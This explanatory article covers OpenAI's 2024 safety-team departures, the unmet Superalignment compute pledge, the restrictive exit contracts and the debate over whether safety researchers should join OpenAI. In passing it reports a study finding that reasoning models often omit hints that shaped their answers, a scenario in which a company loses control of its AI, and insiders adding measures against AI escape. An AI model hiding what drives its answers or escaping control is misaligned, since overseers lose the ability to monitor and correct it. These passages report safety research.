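# Whether safety researchers should join OpenAI after the 2024 safety-team departures

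## What happened at OpenAI in 2024?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit in late 2015 and later added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for very large computers. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The company has always employed safety researchers to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Some test and monitor models or work on policy, while others work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2024 many of the most senior safety researchers left, and people who share their concerns have argued since then about whether to take jobs at OpenAI.

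The trouble became public in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining only that he had been "not consistently candid" with its members. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member, voted for the firing and gave Altman the news. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in *The New Yorker* that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of internal messages to make the case. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes their investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*. Another director, Helen Toner, complained that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, he arranged to take most of them to Microsoft, and within days he was chief executive again. Sutskever said he deeply regretted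 his part. He and several of the other directors who had removed Altman left the board.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Developers at the time aligned models by methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. These methods work only while people can tell good answers from bad, and Sutskever and Leike expected them to fail for systems well beyond human ability, as they explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

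Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it at great scale to do the rest of the research. Other AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. The team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. The two men gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems and acknowledged that they might not succeed.

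A plan like this needs computing power, or compute, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not anything it acquired later. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total after four years. OpenAI also tied the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute, and it published no schedule for allocating it.

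*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, May 2024) drew on six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 stock of compute. One said it never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and management routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Five of the six sources said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while the sixth said it had been there from the start. Sutskever never came back to work after the crisis, and nobody else on the team had the standing to win an argument about compute. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

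Farrow and Marantz reported in April 2026 that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

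Comparing 2% with 20% may overstate the gap, because the 2% seems to be a share of all of OpenAI's compute, while the 20% pledge applied only to its July 2023 stock. One could also argue that nobody can break a four-year promise in ten months, but Murati's reported answer is hard to reconcile with that defence, because an executive who meant to deliver the compute later would presumably have said so.

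### Resignations, firings and the end of the team

Some safety staff left before the team's leaders did. People left in different ways and gave different reasons, though public discussion has often treated the departures as one event.

| Person | Role | Left in 2024 | Manner of leaving | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | Resigned | None |
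| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April | Fired | Alleged leak of confidential information |
| Pavel Izmailov | Safety researcher | April | Fired | Alleged leak of confidential information |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Resigned in protest | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, team co-lead | May | Resigned | A new project of personal meaning |
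| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, team co-lead | May | Resigned in protest | Disagreement over the company's priorities |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Resigned | Independence and freedom to publish |

The two firings are the hardest to interpret. In his May 2024 post *OpenAI*, thezvi judged from the public claims that the breach had been technical and harmless. But because people are reluctant to describe exactly what leaked, he allowed that OpenAI may have had no choice but to fire them.

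Sutskever and Leike announced their exits within hours of each other on 14 May, a day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) observed that Sutskever did not appear to be leaving over safety. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote only that he had resigned. By the end of that week, OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, then about 25 people, and was reassigning its members. John Schulman, another cofounder, became responsible for the alignment work but had no dedicated team to do it.

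### Leike's thread and the company's replies

On 17 May Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including in areas well beyond his own team's subject, such as security, monitoring, robustness against attack and effects on society.

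Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer joint response. They wrote that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had adopted a Preparedness Framework to make its safety work more systematic. They also wrote that they would delay releases if they needed more time to meet their safety bar.

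Leike said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had at times struggled to get the computing power it needed. In their joint answer, Altman and Brockman mentioned neither compute nor the 20% pledge.

Leike's broadest charge was that OpenAI had for years put "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture. Altman and Brockman did not address this directly, but described an approach built on rigorous testing, tight feedback and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. If so, the two sides disagreed about method as well as money, since Sutskever and Leike had founded the team on the view that human supervision would stop working once models became capable enough. Thezvi found nothing new in the joint answer.

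Leike told his colleagues that they could change the culture and that he was counting on them. He did not urge them to leave too.

### The exit contracts

Few people who left OpenAI had spoken as openly as Leike. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on the day of his thread, showed that the reason was an agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which Piper, a journalist, had seen.

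OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a form of equity that for many people was worth more than their salary. Units vest over time, and employees would ordinarily expect to keep those that had vested. But the joining paperwork required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days, or the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry.

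The document employees received when they resigned went much further. It contained a nondisparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, even on the basis of public information. A secrecy clause made it a breach to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

On 22 May the news site Vox, where Piper worked, published leaked documents that showed how OpenAI applied the pressure. In two cases departing employees had seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity". Another departing employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional company-organised sales that are the only way for staff to turn their units into money. This let OpenAI truthfully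 say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while still making the equity's value depend on a signature. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left in April. In a forum discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted on joining. According to simeon_c, OpenAI restored his equity after Piper's reporting.

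Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. The leaked documents fit poorly with these accounts. Kwon had signed a termination letter that plainly stated the sixty-day condition. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the company wide discretion to cancel units and to bar holders from selling. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. The absence of clawbacks is not very reassuring either, because a person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody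 before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, so OpenAI would have had no occasion to carry out the threat.

The company withdrew most of these terms within a week of Piper's first article. It removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from existing promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon apologised for the distress caused. OpenAI made no firm commitment on tender offers, but told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

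Before May 2024, an outsider could reason that if something were badly wrong at OpenAI, some of the people who had left would say so, and few had. The contracts greatly weaken that argument. People who had signed would have kept quiet whether they were content or worried, and because the secrecy clause barred them from mentioning the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whose silence to discount. Former employees could still praise the company, which skewed what the public heard. Sutskever's warm farewell calls for similar caution, because Piper later wrote that his agreement was mutual, and OpenAI's release did not cover mutual agreements.

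Silence from former employees does not necessarily mean suppressed criticism, however. One who had signed wrote afterwards that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. In this person's experience, confidentiality duties and the informal power of AI companies did more to discourage people from speaking.

### The departures after May

People continued to leave over the summer. In August, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's count, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he classed as working on AGI safety rather than on the safety of existing products. OpenAI's spokesperson did not give a different figure but said the company was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Those who had left included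 Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work only in May, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

Kokotajlo could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. He said some former Superalignment team members had been able to continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. He also complained of a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and of the communications and lobbying departments' growing influence over what was fit to publish.

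Limits on publishing also contributed to the last prominent departure of the year. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness and one of the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, resigned in October after six years at OpenAI. He had advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were to develop and govern increasingly capable AI. In a post explaining his decision, he said that some publishing restrictions were reasonable for a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He had already told the leadership a fair amount of what he thought it needed to do, and he expected to have more impact as an independent researcher in the nonprofit sector. He thought no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

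Brundage left on good terms. OpenAI offered to support his later work, and he told colleagues that the company still needed employees who cared about its mission. The AGI Readiness team closed when he left. Its economists moved to a group under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and OpenAI distributed the other members among existing teams. Brundage handed some of the projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

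## Is it better to work inside OpenAI or to stay away?

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that in many or most cases other people should work at OpenAI. He thought regulation left most decisions about frontier AI to the people inside the companies, so every employee helped shape how OpenAI would handle very capable systems. He considered safety and security work especially valuable, but he also approved of people doing capabilities or product work while pushing for caution. He made an exception for some policy research, because outsiders can publish more freely and readers reasonably suspect industry researchers of bias. He wrote the post in his last week at the company, and admitted in it that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

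Many people who share his worries about AI disagree with him. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that could reduce major global risks, covers both sides in detail in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it substantially updated in August 2024, after the resignations. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk are among the most valuable anywhere, but would steer people away from most other jobs at frontier companies unless they trust the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

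### The case for joining

One reason to join OpenAI is that researchers at a frontier company can study models that outsiders cannot access, with more computing power, better experimental tools and stronger collaborators. People who write safety procedures can also talk to the engineers who will have to follow them. However, OpenAI's Superalignment team received far less compute than it expected, so a job there does not guarantee a researcher access to the company's resources. Still, even 1% of a frontier company's compute may be more than a university or nonprofit could afford.

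Supporters also argue that OpenAI may build AGI whether or not any particular safety researcher joins. If it does, the danger will depend partly on precautions that someone inside the company has to put in place. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage misaligned AI could do, imagined a developer in a great hurry that sometimes talks about AI risk but does little about misalignment. Ten of its employees are seriously worried. They can gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, introduce measures that make it harder for an AI to escape, and do alignment research.

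The ten have little influence in the company. Shlegeris sometimes pictured them with 3% of its compute, and he assumed that managers would scrap any measure that made other people's work harder. The company has to find it easier to tolerate the group than to fire it. He concluded that ten such people would be much better than none, especially if researchers elsewhere developed techniques for them that need few resources. He was describing a type of company and did not name OpenAI.

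One reader, citing experience at Google, replied that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work. This reader also thought 0.3% of compute was more realistic than 3%, because ten people among a thousand researchers might start with 1%, but a company would give less to work it valued less. The same reader accepted that the group could do useful research with 0.3% and could probably review the company's internal use of AI after the fact without much disruption. Another objection was that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve little. A defender of the argument agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, which makes the argument a good reason for only some people to join.

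If a few people can make a large difference where almost nobody else is trying, the 2024 departures made the next safety researcher at OpenAI more valuable. This does not follow if the conditions that drove people out also made the work futile.

An insider may also see a danger before the public does and warn others. However, companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a new employee may never see the decisive evidence. Anyone who goes public will probably lose access to sensitive work, even if the law prevents dismissal, so each insider may get only one public warning. They may wait too long to use it, because danger can build up gradually, without a single event that outsiders would accept as proof. Employees can raise concerns internally more than once, with colleagues who can check the evidence. But 80,000 Hours expects that complaints, whistleblowing and resignations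 will often change nothing, and advises people not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture.

A job at OpenAI can build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help a person do more good later. This matters most to people early in their careers, who have less to contribute directly and more time to use what they learn. But a financial stake in OpenAI may trouble later employers that need independent staff, such as governments and outside evaluators, and pay that rewards long service makes it harder to leave. People can now gain experience at government institutes, nonprofits and academic groups instead, though few of these offer as close a view of how a frontier AI company works.

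### The case for staying away

Most jobs at a frontier company help it build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make AI safe. Safety jobs can have the same effect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into a popular product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

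Slowing AI research may also carry risks. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, developers could later make a sudden leap by using all the new hardware at once. OpenAI has argued that developing and releasing AI early gives society more time to adapt. 80,000 Hours thinks Altman's attempts to expand the supply of compute undermine that defence in OpenAI's case, since more hardware makes faster progress possible.

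Opponents also worry about safetywashing. A safety team may reassure regulators, customers and recruits even if managers ignore its findings, and respected researchers add to the company's credibility. An alignment job title offers little protection against this, because the company decides what work to call alignment. Applicants can look at what a team has published and ask what its findings have changed. This is useful, but the published record may be incomplete because the company reviews its researchers' publications.

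Pay and colleagues can also change what a person believes. Some people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at frontier companies for this reason. New employees acquire a stake in the company and spend their days with people who mostly believe in what it is doing. Managers can get them to abandon safety work without ordering them to, by offering a series of borderline projects, each with some plausible safety benefit, until refusing one seems unreasonable. 80,000 Hours doubts that many people would completely reverse their views, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company, save money and be ready to quit. But people whose judgement has shifted may believe that the time to quit has not come. They would be better protected if they wrote down in advance what would make them resign and showed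 the list to someone outside the company.

### Complicity and replaceability

These arguments are about consequences, so new evidence could change the answer. Some opponents also object on moral grounds that it is wrong to take part in a dangerous enterprise, even if somebody else would do the same work. Someone who believes this could accept every forecast made by a person joining OpenAI and still refuse the job. A safety researcher might reply that reducing a danger is different from contributing to it. This reply is more convincing from someone who protects models from theft than from someone whose alignment research also makes the models easier to sell.

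80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if the work would go ahead without you, but thinks it too dogmatic to rule out every harmful act that is part of a plan to do more good. Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, set a stricter rule for advising others, writing in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that the board would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else. Barnes considered that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

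Replaceability affects the claim about consequences. As an illustration, suppose your safety work at OpenAI would do 10 units of good and the acceleration you caused would do 2 units of harm, for a net contribution of 8. Your best outside job would contribute 4, after allowing for whoever would otherwise fill it. If you join OpenAI, you add 8, but you give up the 4 and displace whatever the next hire would have contributed.

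| What happens if you decline | Next hire's net contribution | Net value of your joining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes the post whose work is worth 7 and whose acceleration costs 1.5 | 5.5 | 8 − 5.5 − 4 = −1.5 |
| Someone takes the post whose work is worth 3 and whose acceleration costs 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 − 1.5 − 4 = +2.5 |
| The post stays empty | 0 | 8 − 0 − 4 = +4 |

Your own work is identical in every row, so whether you should join depends on the net contribution of the candidate who would otherwise get the job. You break even if that contribution is exactly 4. The calculation leaves out what that candidate would do if you took the job. Joining looks better if they go on to do good safety work at a nonprofit, and worse if they take a capabilities job.

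80,000 Hours distrusts the argument that someone else would take the job anyway, particularly when people use it to excuse harmful work. A job offer suggests that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant may add to the total work done and displace nobody. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much.

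An anonymous adviser made a related argument, noting that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more person would barely speed up the field but could learn enough to contribute far more to safety later. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but worries that people could justify unethical actions in the same way.

### What the resignations prove

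In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, treated the 2024 resignations as a signal that people would be unlikely to send unless they meant it. He considered OpenAI arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, because it had the best models, excellent staff and enormous resources. People who believed the danger was deadly serious would give this up, he argued, only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to supporting safety work. He did not believe that Sutskever and Leike were protecting obsolete jobs, because both could have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on capabilities.

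The resignations are good evidence that several well-informed people had lost trust in OpenAI, but Salib's conclusion is too strong. A researcher might leave because another employer offered access to similar models and better support, even if OpenAI still backed some safety work. Salib also treated Sutskever's exit as a warning sign, although Sutskever had publicly expressed confidence in the company.

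In the discussion below *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies were not. Another participant had spoken to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough. Most had found the work very unpleasant and believed their research would go better elsewhere. Depending on their skills, this participant usually advised such people to stay if their company had very few safety staff.

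Others in the discussion doubted that the leavers should have stayed, because the leavers knew from experience how little they could achieve there. But the people who remained had inside knowledge too, and by Kokotajlo's count they made up about half of the AGI safety staff. A resignation probably deserves more weight than a decision to stay, because people often give up money by leaving. Even so, the leavers complained mostly about the leadership and preparation for future models, so their complaints are weaker evidence about a job such as protecting existing models from theft.

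Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought closing the Superalignment team was probably healthy. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, Ball (2024) argued that a separate safety team can easily become an internal watchdog whose warnings product engineers learn to discount. Before the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters, safety teams had raised the relevant problems, but managers ignored them, partly because the organisations treated safety as a formality. Ball also thought separate teams could focus so much on compliance that they missed larger dangers, as he believed had happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He wanted every team that builds frontier AI to be responsible for alignment.

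One of Ball's readers objected that the Superalignment team was a research project and that a different OpenAI team was closer to a watchdog. Ball had conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the team did core research. This is a serious weakness in his argument, because engineers can share responsibility for the safety of the product they are building but have little reason to spend years on methods for models that do not exist yet. Still, if Ball is right about product safety, a researcher might do useful work at OpenAI without belonging to a separate safety team.

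### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours had to apply these arguments in practice because its job board listed jobs at OpenAI. Many of the board's users come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. In February 2024, a staff member was still defending the decision to list some non-safety roles at AI companies.

On 3 July 2024, Raymond Arnold called for 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI from its job board entirely. His post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024), cited the compute pledge, the exit contracts, Altman's dealings with the board of directors and the doubts of former staff. Arnold accepted that certain people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and a detailed understanding of the company. A public job board would also attract people who had neither. He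 said that an apology or a new safety team would do little to reassure him, but that he would reassess the company if Altman really left.

In a reply the same day, Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and no longer trusted it to prioritise safety. But Barnes argued that the job board listed useful roles without endorsing the employers. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Even a reckless company would not want its models to leak to competitors, and preventing leaks would be good for the world. Barnes expected safety staff to come second to capabilities work but thought they could still do important work.

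Arnold then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. He cited an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher that mostly described writing code and running machine-learning experiments, and he put the chance that it was really a capabilities job at 60%. Barnes relied on OpenAI's description of the team, which was supposed to keep AI systems following human intent once people could no longer supervise them directly. Barnes would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI made its stated goal less focused on safety. Arnold thought the broken compute pledge was reason enough not to rely on the company's descriptions. Barnes's test could reveal a mistake only after a recruit had spent a year in the job.

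A commenter, Elizabeth, asked who could do good safety work at OpenAI yet would need a job board to learn of a job there. She excluded security specialists, who might not otherwise think of applying. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing valuable jobs at harmful organisations, conceded that he was not convinced such people existed. This is a strong argument against advertising the jobs, but it does not show that a well-qualified person should refuse one.

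Much of the remaining disagreement was about disclaimers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought many readers would treat any listing as an endorsement, and suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Habryka, also a commenter, drafted a warning that compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm. Cotton-Barratt wrote a milder draft that kept the comparison.

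80,000 Hours adopted neither version. Its original note called OpenAI a "leading" company and mentioned news stories about its safety work. On 5 July Barnes changed the note to clarify that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and not necessarily others. By 8 August the note described those positions only as "posted" by 80,000 Hours, and also mentioned concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's treatment of staff.

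The note was much harsher by March 2026. 80,000 Hours said it had concerns about OpenAI's safety record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It still listed 30 jobs in safety, policy and security because it thought such work could be extremely important if OpenAI created AGI in the next decade. It also suggested that anyone with an offer from OpenAI contact 80,000 Hours for advice. Its opinion of the company was now much closer to Arnold's, but it had not accepted his remedy.

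This policy does not appear to have changed since March 2026. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, July 2026), the board's last major announcement, said it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change to concentrate on AI, but announced no change for OpenAI. In November, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still listed an OpenAI safety job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which involves studying the risks of AI that improves itself. That board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, Probably Good, so 80,000 Hours was probably still advertising safety jobs at OpenAI.

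## Where did the researchers who left go, and what did leaving achieve?

The best-known safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 went to other AI developers, founded nonprofits or became public critics of the company. Several have since changed jobs again, and one has returned to OpenAI.

| Destination | Person | After leaving OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead alignment research |
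| Rival developer | John Schulman | Joined Anthropic in August 2024, then Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 |
| Rival developer | Ilya Sutskever | Cofounded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and now runs it |
| Rival developer, then OpenAI | Lilian Weng | Cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Independent body | Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development |
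| Independent body | Miles Brundage | Founded AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies |
| Public criticism | William Saunders | Testified to the US Senate in September 2024 |
| Public criticism | Steven Adler | Writes about OpenAI's safety practices and AI policy |

These eight people are well known because they held senior posts, later founded something or spoke out, so listing them probably makes leaving look more productive than it usually was. Goldman named several others who left in 2024 and have had much less public attention, including Yuri Burda and Steven Bills. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), Weng's Safety Systems team alone had more than 80 people when she left. Few of them have said publicly why they stayed or left.

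### Rival developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. Leike joined it two weeks after resigning and said he would continue the superalignment mission there, including work on training strong models with supervision from weaker ones. He had struggled to get computing power for largely the same agenda at OpenAI.

Leike, Schulman and Jonathan Uesato, who had also left OpenAI in 2024, worked with others on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. The team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Developers therefore cannot count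 on catching a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. The research may not have required leaving OpenAI, because the company's own researchers published related work on monitoring models' reasoning in the same year.

Schulman's career fits the story of a safety exodus less well. When he left, he wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but also that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before moving to Thinking Machines Lab, the company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. In September 2026, Patel interviewed him and other researchers at "openish companies", developers that share more of their work than the largest ones do, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

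Weng helped found Thinking Machines too. She left in July 2026, writing that the stress and workload were more than her health could sustain. A day later OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). The Chinese site 虎嗅网, in *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), said she left OpenAI in 2024 to explore something new and found no sign of a disagreement. If that is right, her return is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problems that drove others out. Her new job also appears to be mainly about speeding up research, although people who understand recursive self-improvement well could help make it safer.

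Sutskever gained control over a whole company's priorities, which no employer could have given him. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has one goal and one planned product, and it promised to develop safety and capabilities together without chasing frequent releases. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It also has access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

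SSI had much less safety work to show. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). By late August 2026, investors were hinting that a first model was close, and rumours suggested it could keep learning after release. A commentator told Globes that nothing guaranteed the model would be more secure, and that constant learning might change it in unexpected ways. Outsiders cannot judge SSI's approach to safety until the company publishes something they can examine.

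People change companies for many reasons, so not every move is a judgement about safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) listed pay, status, computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose a technical approach among the reasons. SSI itself lost its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

### Independent bodies

Kokotajlo had complained that OpenAI discouraged staff from publishing research on the risks of AGI. At the AI Futures Project he could write about those risks freely. In April 2025 he and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In one ending the leading company keeps racing and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and keeps control. The scenario reached readers well outside the field, including Vice President JD Vance, who said he had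 read it. In July 2026 the project published a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks covered in *AISN #77* (2026).

A widely read scenario can change what people discuss, but it is hard to show that it changed what any company did. Its forecasts also depend on public information and the forecasters' judgement. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, but his knowledge of its unreleased models quickly went out of date.

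Brundage wanted independence and fewer limits on publishing. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which develops standards and methods for others to use in auditing companies but does not conduct audits itself. Brundage and a large group of coauthors proposed that outside auditors check AI developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to the companies' private information. The lowest of the four proposed levels of assurance resembles the limited outside testing that some companies already allow, and the highest would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

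Brundage can argue for such a scheme without the suspicion of bias that an OpenAI employee would face, but he can't make anyone accept it. The scheme depends on companies granting access or governments requiring them to.

### Public criticism

Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI's security had been weak for long periods. He said he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This testimony required inside knowledge, and a current employee would have risked a great deal by giving it.

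Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised similar worries while at OpenAI. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had written a memo about the danger of espionage and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI's human resources department gave him a warning. When the company later fired him for an alleged leak, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his firing and disputed his description of its security. The two men's accounts support each other on the weakness of the controls, but not on the reason for the firing.

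Adler left in late 2024 after working on product safety and on tests for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 he welcomed OpenAI's update to its Preparedness Framework for severe risks, but pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests can reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. The promise and the update were both public, but someone who had done this kind of testing was more likely to notice the omission and understand why it mattered.

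### What the leavers gave up

The senior researchers who left gave up more influence than the junior ones. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety decisions, and Schulman and Weng were among its first members. Both gave up their seats within six months. Kokotajlo had much less influence to give up. In 2023 he had urged Altman to put more of the company's effort into safety, and he said Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He told Goldman he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

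All the researchers who left lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models and internal test results. Those who joined Anthropic gained access to its models, while those at nonprofits and the independent critics have to work mostly with what companies publish. Former employees can still explain how OpenAI worked when they were there, but this knowledge becomes less useful as the company changes.

Even so, Kokotajlo did not regret joining. He thought he had learned useful things and had probably made a positive difference, but he regretted not leaving sooner.

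### Joint appeals and their results

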